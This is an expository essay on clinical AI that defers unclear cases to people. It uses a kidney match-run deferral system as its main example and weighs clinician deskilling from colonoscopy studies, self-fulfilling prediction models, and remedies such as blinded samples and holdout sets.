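The kidney and triage screens described above leave every decision to a person. Software could instead act on the clear cases and pass the unclear ones to a person without a recommendation, which is called deferral by the system. This would free staff for the cases where their judgement matters most, if the software picks the right cases and people who decide fewer of them can still do it well.

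### Whether a kidney should leave the match run

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built such a system for organ procurement organisations (OPOs). It advises whether to keep offering a kidney down the match run or to take it out of sequence, which skips patients higher on the list. The advice depends on *p*, the chance that a hospital accepts the kidney for a patient in the first 100 places on the list. Among kidneys that no hospital had accepted within those 100 places, 58% went unused, compared with 20% at the start of the list.

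Keeping a kidney in the match run costs 1 if no hospital accepts it early, because it may go to waste. Taking it out costs β if a hospital would have accepted it early, because patients lose their turn for nothing. The expected costs are:

cost of staying = 1 − p

cost of leaving = βp

Staying is expected to do less harm when *p* is above 1/(1 + β). Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, which treats skipping patients needlessly as half as bad as risking the kidney. That makes the threshold 2/3.

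The system can only estimate *p*. It uses two models made of readable rules: a decision tree, and 80 rules taken from a random forest. For each rule, the researchers counted how often hospitals had accepted matching kidneys early and calculated a 99% confidence interval. A model produces a result only if its whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. The system acts if at least one model produces a result and the results don't conflict. Otherwise, it passes the kidney on.

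For a kidney with a KDPI above 90.5%, scarring in more than 20% of its filtering units and damaged blood vessels, the tree's interval is 0.032 to 0.067. Even at the top of that range, the loss is 0.93 for staying and 0.03 for leaving, so the kidney leaves the match run.

Another kidney has a KDPI of 41.5% or less and no extreme creatinine reading, but scarring in at least 10% of the tissue between the filtering units. Its interval is 0.486 to 0.710. Leaving has the lower expected loss at the low end of that range (0.24 against 0.51), but staying does at the high end (0.29 against 0.36). None of the forest's rules covers this kidney, so the system refers it to a person.

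If β were 0.25, the threshold would be 0.8 and the second kidney would leave the match run, but if β were 2, the threshold would be one third and the kidney would stay. How much skipping patients matters is a value judgment, so whoever sets β also decides which kidneys a person looks at.

A case is clear when one action is clearly better, even if the outcome is uncertain. For one group of kidneys, the interval for the chance of early acceptance was 0.682 to 0.764, so the system keeps them in the match run, even though 24% to 32% of them will probably not be accepted early. The rules also cover only what is in the donor's record. A triage tool that worked this way could classify a patient with an ordinary chart as a clear case, and a nurse who saw that the patient was grey and sweating would have no say.

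### Which kidneys the system passed on

Pollack and colleagues tested the system on 21,574 kidneys and compared it with XGBoost, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. They counted a recommendation as right if it kept a kidney that hospitals had accepted early or removed one they had not accepted early.

| How the system handled the kidney | Kidneys | Accuracy of the readable rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
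|---|---|---|---|
| Both models gave the same answer | 17,121 (79.4%) | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree gave an answer | 1,689 (7.8%) | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest's rules gave an answer | 1,371 (6.4%) | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Passed on | 1,393 (6.5%) | no answer | 70.4% |

The system resolved 93.5% of the kidneys and passed on the other 6.5%. Its overall accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost, but the 80.2% includes XGBoost's answers for the kidneys the system passed on.

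Those kidneys were not the hardest to predict. Both the readable rules and XGBoost did worse on the 3,060 kidneys where only one model gave an answer, and the system acted on all of them. Some of that inaccuracy is deliberate. With a threshold of 2/3, the system removes a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance, which will look like a mistake six times out of ten. But XGBoost used the same threshold and its errors did less harm, so the threshold doesn't explain all of the readable rules' inaccuracy.

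A stricter system could act only when both models agree. It would pass on 20.6% of kidneys, and the average cost per kidney would fall from 0.143 to 0.135 if XGBoost decided the rest. If people decided them, an OPO's staff would have to assess more than three times as many kidneys.

Most of the kidneys that are difficult to judge are of middling quality. Among kidneys with a KDPI from 60% to 70%, the system gave no answer for 16.0%, and only one of its two models gave an answer for another 36.5%. At a KDPI of 85% or higher, the two models agreed on 94.9%. Part of that agreement probably comes from the consent rule, which leaves fewer patients eligible for these kidneys and so can make a kidney clearly hard to place even when it isn't clearly poor.

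### What the test could not show

The benchmark was past practice, so the system got credit for predicting a refusal even if surgeons had refused a good kidney for a bad reason. This benchmark is defensible for an organ procurement organization, which needs to know whether anyone will take the kidney, but it gives no evidence that the refusals were sound.

The researchers also left out donors whose kidneys had gone out of sequence, so their data contain no examples of the action the system recommends for hard-to-place kidneys. The system flagged 70.1% of the unused kidneys with a KDPI below 85%. Pollack and colleagues project that it could have flagged about 3,700 of the kidneys that went unused in 2023. We don't know how many of those would have reached a patient, and the system does not suggest which hospital to try.

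The kidneys used to test the system came from the same years as those used to train it, 2016 to 2019 and 2023 to mid-2025. Between those two periods, the share that hospitals accepted early fell from 71.8% to 57.8%. A system in daily use would have to handle the next such change, and randomly splitting old data does not test whether it can.

The study's biggest gap is that XGBoost stood in for the human reviewers, so it shows how often the system would refer a case to a person but not whether that person could judge it correctly. Even XGBoost gets 30% of the referred cases wrong, so by the earlier override calculation, people have more room to help with these than with the clear ones, though they could be wrong just as often.

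### An audit by a language model

Someone can check 113 readable rules more easily than 21,574 kidneys. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent built on GPT-6 compare the rules with the medical literature. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and reversing eight.

All eight reversals would keep kidneys that the rules would remove from the match run. Six concern high creatinine, which can result from a temporary kidney injury. The researchers had told the agent to look at such rules first and had encouraged it to keep or reverse rules freely. The agent chose its own literature and criteria. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how many rules are sound, and Pollack and colleagues present the audit as a proof of concept.

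The reversals also mix up whether a kidney is good with whether surgeons will accept it. One of the rules covers kidneys with a KDPI of 43.5% or less and very high creatinine, from donors whose recorded cause of death was not lack of oxygen. The agent cited studies suggesting that injured kidneys like these can last as well as others, but hospitals had accepted only about 16% to 53% of them early. If surgeons keep refusing them, leaving such a kidney in the match run means more refusals and more hours in cold storage, however good it is. The studies are a reason to change surgeons' minds, but until that happens, they may be an even better reason to send the kidney to a hospital that already accepts such organs. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge, for a similar rule, that the reversal makes sense only if clinicians' decisions catch up with the research.

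### Working alone after working with AI

Pollack and colleagues argue that automating the easy decisions lets a limited number of experts concentrate on the hard ones. Automation also changes what those experts practise. A coordinator who used to make this decision for 200 kidneys a year would make it for about 13, nearly all of them ambiguous.

The best-known evidence that people lose skill in such conditions comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, from the three months before it was introduced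 and the three months after.

Before, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, although these were rare.

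The comparison has weaknesses, many of which Budzyń and colleagues list. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

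Another result in the study supports the doubts. With the AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no higher than their earlier rate without it. Randomised trials suggest that such tools add about eight percentage points. If the endoscopists had only become worse at working alone, the assisted rate should have been higher than that earlier rate. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients would have lowered both the assisted and unassisted rates, as would an AI that made people search less carefully even while it was on.

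If the loss is real, it also distorts trials of AI. Assisted colonoscopies show a gain of 2.9 percentage points over unassisted ones done after the AI arrived, but a loss of 3.1 points compared with those done before it arrived.

Other studies have not found the same fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared after adjustment. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had made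 no measurable difference to this group while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at one centre. Unaided detection did not decline, and endoscopists who were already good at it improved. The research team included developers of the AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better independent work, but the study had only six participants.

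Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in study design that might reconcile the results. They measured performance after removing the AI, while the Polish endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. The drop in the Polish endoscopists' performance could be a lapse in attention that ends once people know they won't have the AI's help. Sánchez describes the evidence for lost skill as a "signal" from a single before-and-after study, and that still seems right.

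When the system defers to a person, though, a lapse would be almost as bad as a loss. Like the Polish endoscopists, whoever receives the unclear 6.5% usually works with AI and occasionally without it. Suppose OPO staff would at first decide 75% of those kidneys correctly, compared with 70.4% for XGBoost. If they then lost six points, as the endoscopists apparently did, they would be right 69% of the time, and the OPO would do better to use XGBoost's decisions. None of these studies involved triage nurses or transplant staff, so we can only guess whether anything like this would happen to them.

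### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Even an expert who has kept their skills can be misled if the records have changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people dying of cancer. It treats only the patients a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong people. The untreated patients die sooner than they did before, as the model forecast, which makes the model look more accurate.

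The same thing can happen with intensive-care beds. Suppose a hospital has always given a bed to all 200 patients of a certain kind, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, 80 survive with a bed and 70 would survive without one. In group B, 60 survive with a bed and 20 would survive without one. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly forecasts 80% survival for A and 60% for B. Then a shortage leaves only 100 beds, and the hospital gives them to group A, which has the better forecast.

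| Who gets a bed | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the shortage | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Group A only, following the forecast | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Half of each group | 75 | 40 | 115 |
| Group B only | 70 | 60 | 130 |

Following the forecast saves 30 fewer lives than giving the beds to group B, and 15 fewer than splitting them evenly. The forecast accurately predicted survival with a bed, but the hospital needed to know how much a bed would improve the chance of survival.

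The c-statistic, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, would not reveal this. It rises from 0.62 to 0.80 because the gap between the groups has widened. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the c-statistic never falls in a simple setting like this one, where a treatment helps everyone and a hospital that used to give it to everyone now reserves it for patients with good forecasts.

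Comparing the forecasts with outcomes would reveal a problem, since the model forecast 60% survival for group B and only 20% survived. The standard response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model forecasts 80% and 20% survival for the two groups, which matches the outcomes exactly, and giving a bed to a patient in group B now looks like a poor use of it. A doctor who trusts the new forecast mistakes the result of the hospital's own policy for a fact about the patients.

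When the resource goes to patients with bad forecasts, retraining can cause the opposite error. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with a high risk score, and fewer of them fall ill. A model retrained on those women would rate similar women as low risk, and they might go without aspirin. A triage model could make the same error. If patients with a certain pattern of vital signs always get level 2 and prompt treatment, few of them deteriorate, and the retrained model may start recommending level 3.

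### What disappears when everyone defers

Suppose doctors in the example override the forecast and give beds to 10 of the 100 patients in group B. About six of the 10 survive, compared with 18 of the other 90. Anyone who checks the records can see that the beds may be making a large difference. This evidence is imperfect, because doctors may have picked the patients who looked strongest. But if every doctor defers to the forecast, nobody in group B gets a bed and there is nothing to compare.

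Transplantation has already had a case like this. Surgeons used kidneys from donors with hepatitis C even though the old KDPI formula penalized such kidneys, and the results helped show that the penalty was out of date. If surgeons had followed the score, far fewer of those transplants would have happened.

The system that Pollack and colleagues propose could make this kind of change harder to notice. Once it takes a kidney out of the match run, no one finds out whether a hospital would have accepted that kidney in sequence. If researchers retrain the system the way they built it, leaving out donors whose kidneys went out of sequence, the new data will contain very few of the kidneys it predicts will be hard to place. Surgeons could become willing to accept such kidneys without the change ever showing up in the system's predictions.

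### Practice, blinded samples and randomised display

One remedy for lost skill is regular practice without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that clinicians who hand a task to AI practise it less and turn their attention to other things. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their own study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should come next. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) proposes periodic "AI-off anchors", comparable cases that a clinician handles alone, to measure skill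 independently of the AI.

For such an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a department would need about 825 colonoscopies in each period. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each before the AI was introduced. A hospital can therefore find out whether its staff as a group are getting worse, but seldom whether a particular doctor is. Triage departments can collect cases more easily. If nurses enter a level before the software responds, as in the design above, every patient adds to the record of their unaided judgement, although nurses who expect the software to catch their mistakes may take less care.

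Blinded samples would help when the system defers cases to staff. An OPO could mix a random 5% of the clear kidneys in with the unclear ones, without revealing which are which or what the system would do. The coordinator with 13 unclear kidneys a year would also see about nine clear ones. That is still little practice, but staff could no longer assume that every case is unclear, and the OPO could compare their decisions with the system's on the kidneys where the system's predictions are most certain. If staff regularly disagree with the system about one kind of kidney, either their judgment or the rules need review.

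Randomised display can show whether a forecast is good for patients, which neither practice nor blinded review can do. Suppose the hospital in the example sees 2,000 patients during shortages and hides the forecast for a random 200. If doctors divide the beds for those 200 evenly between the groups, 115 survive, or 57.5%. Among the other 1,800, whose doctors see the forecast, 50% survive. That difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance, so the hospital can detect the harm even if nobody understands the cause.

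The hidden group also provides clean data for retraining. This is the main purpose of the "holdout set" that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose, a random group of patients whom doctors treat according to best practice without a risk score. Patients who got a score but no treatment cannot replace this group, because doctors usually had a reason not to treat them.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a useful score from some patients, though it sounds unethical, is better than the alternatives. A model that nobody updates, or that is updated using outcomes its own scores have changed, gives inaccurate scores to everybody. Withholding the score from a small group, called a holdout set, limits the harm to a few people. In their analysis, which assumes that risks change gradually and that a more accurate score prevents more harm, the total harm from this approach grows more slowly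 than the number of patients, so eight times as many patients means about four times the harm. The argument is weaker for a small hospital, which would have to withhold the score from a larger share of its patients to learn anything, and stronger when no one has yet shown that the score helps, because the patients who go without it may then be losing nothing.

Randomising would do the least harm in the unclear cases. Keeping the kidney that should obviously leave the match run would lose about 0.9 on the scale that Pollack and colleagues use. For the kidney with an interval of 0.486 to 0.710, the wrong action loses at most 0.27, and nobody knows which action is wrong. If an OPO randomly chose which kidneys like that left the match run, and recorded which ones reached a patient and how long they lasted, it would learn whether leaving the match run saves them. Under OPTN's rules on the order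 of offers, it could not run this trial on its own authority.
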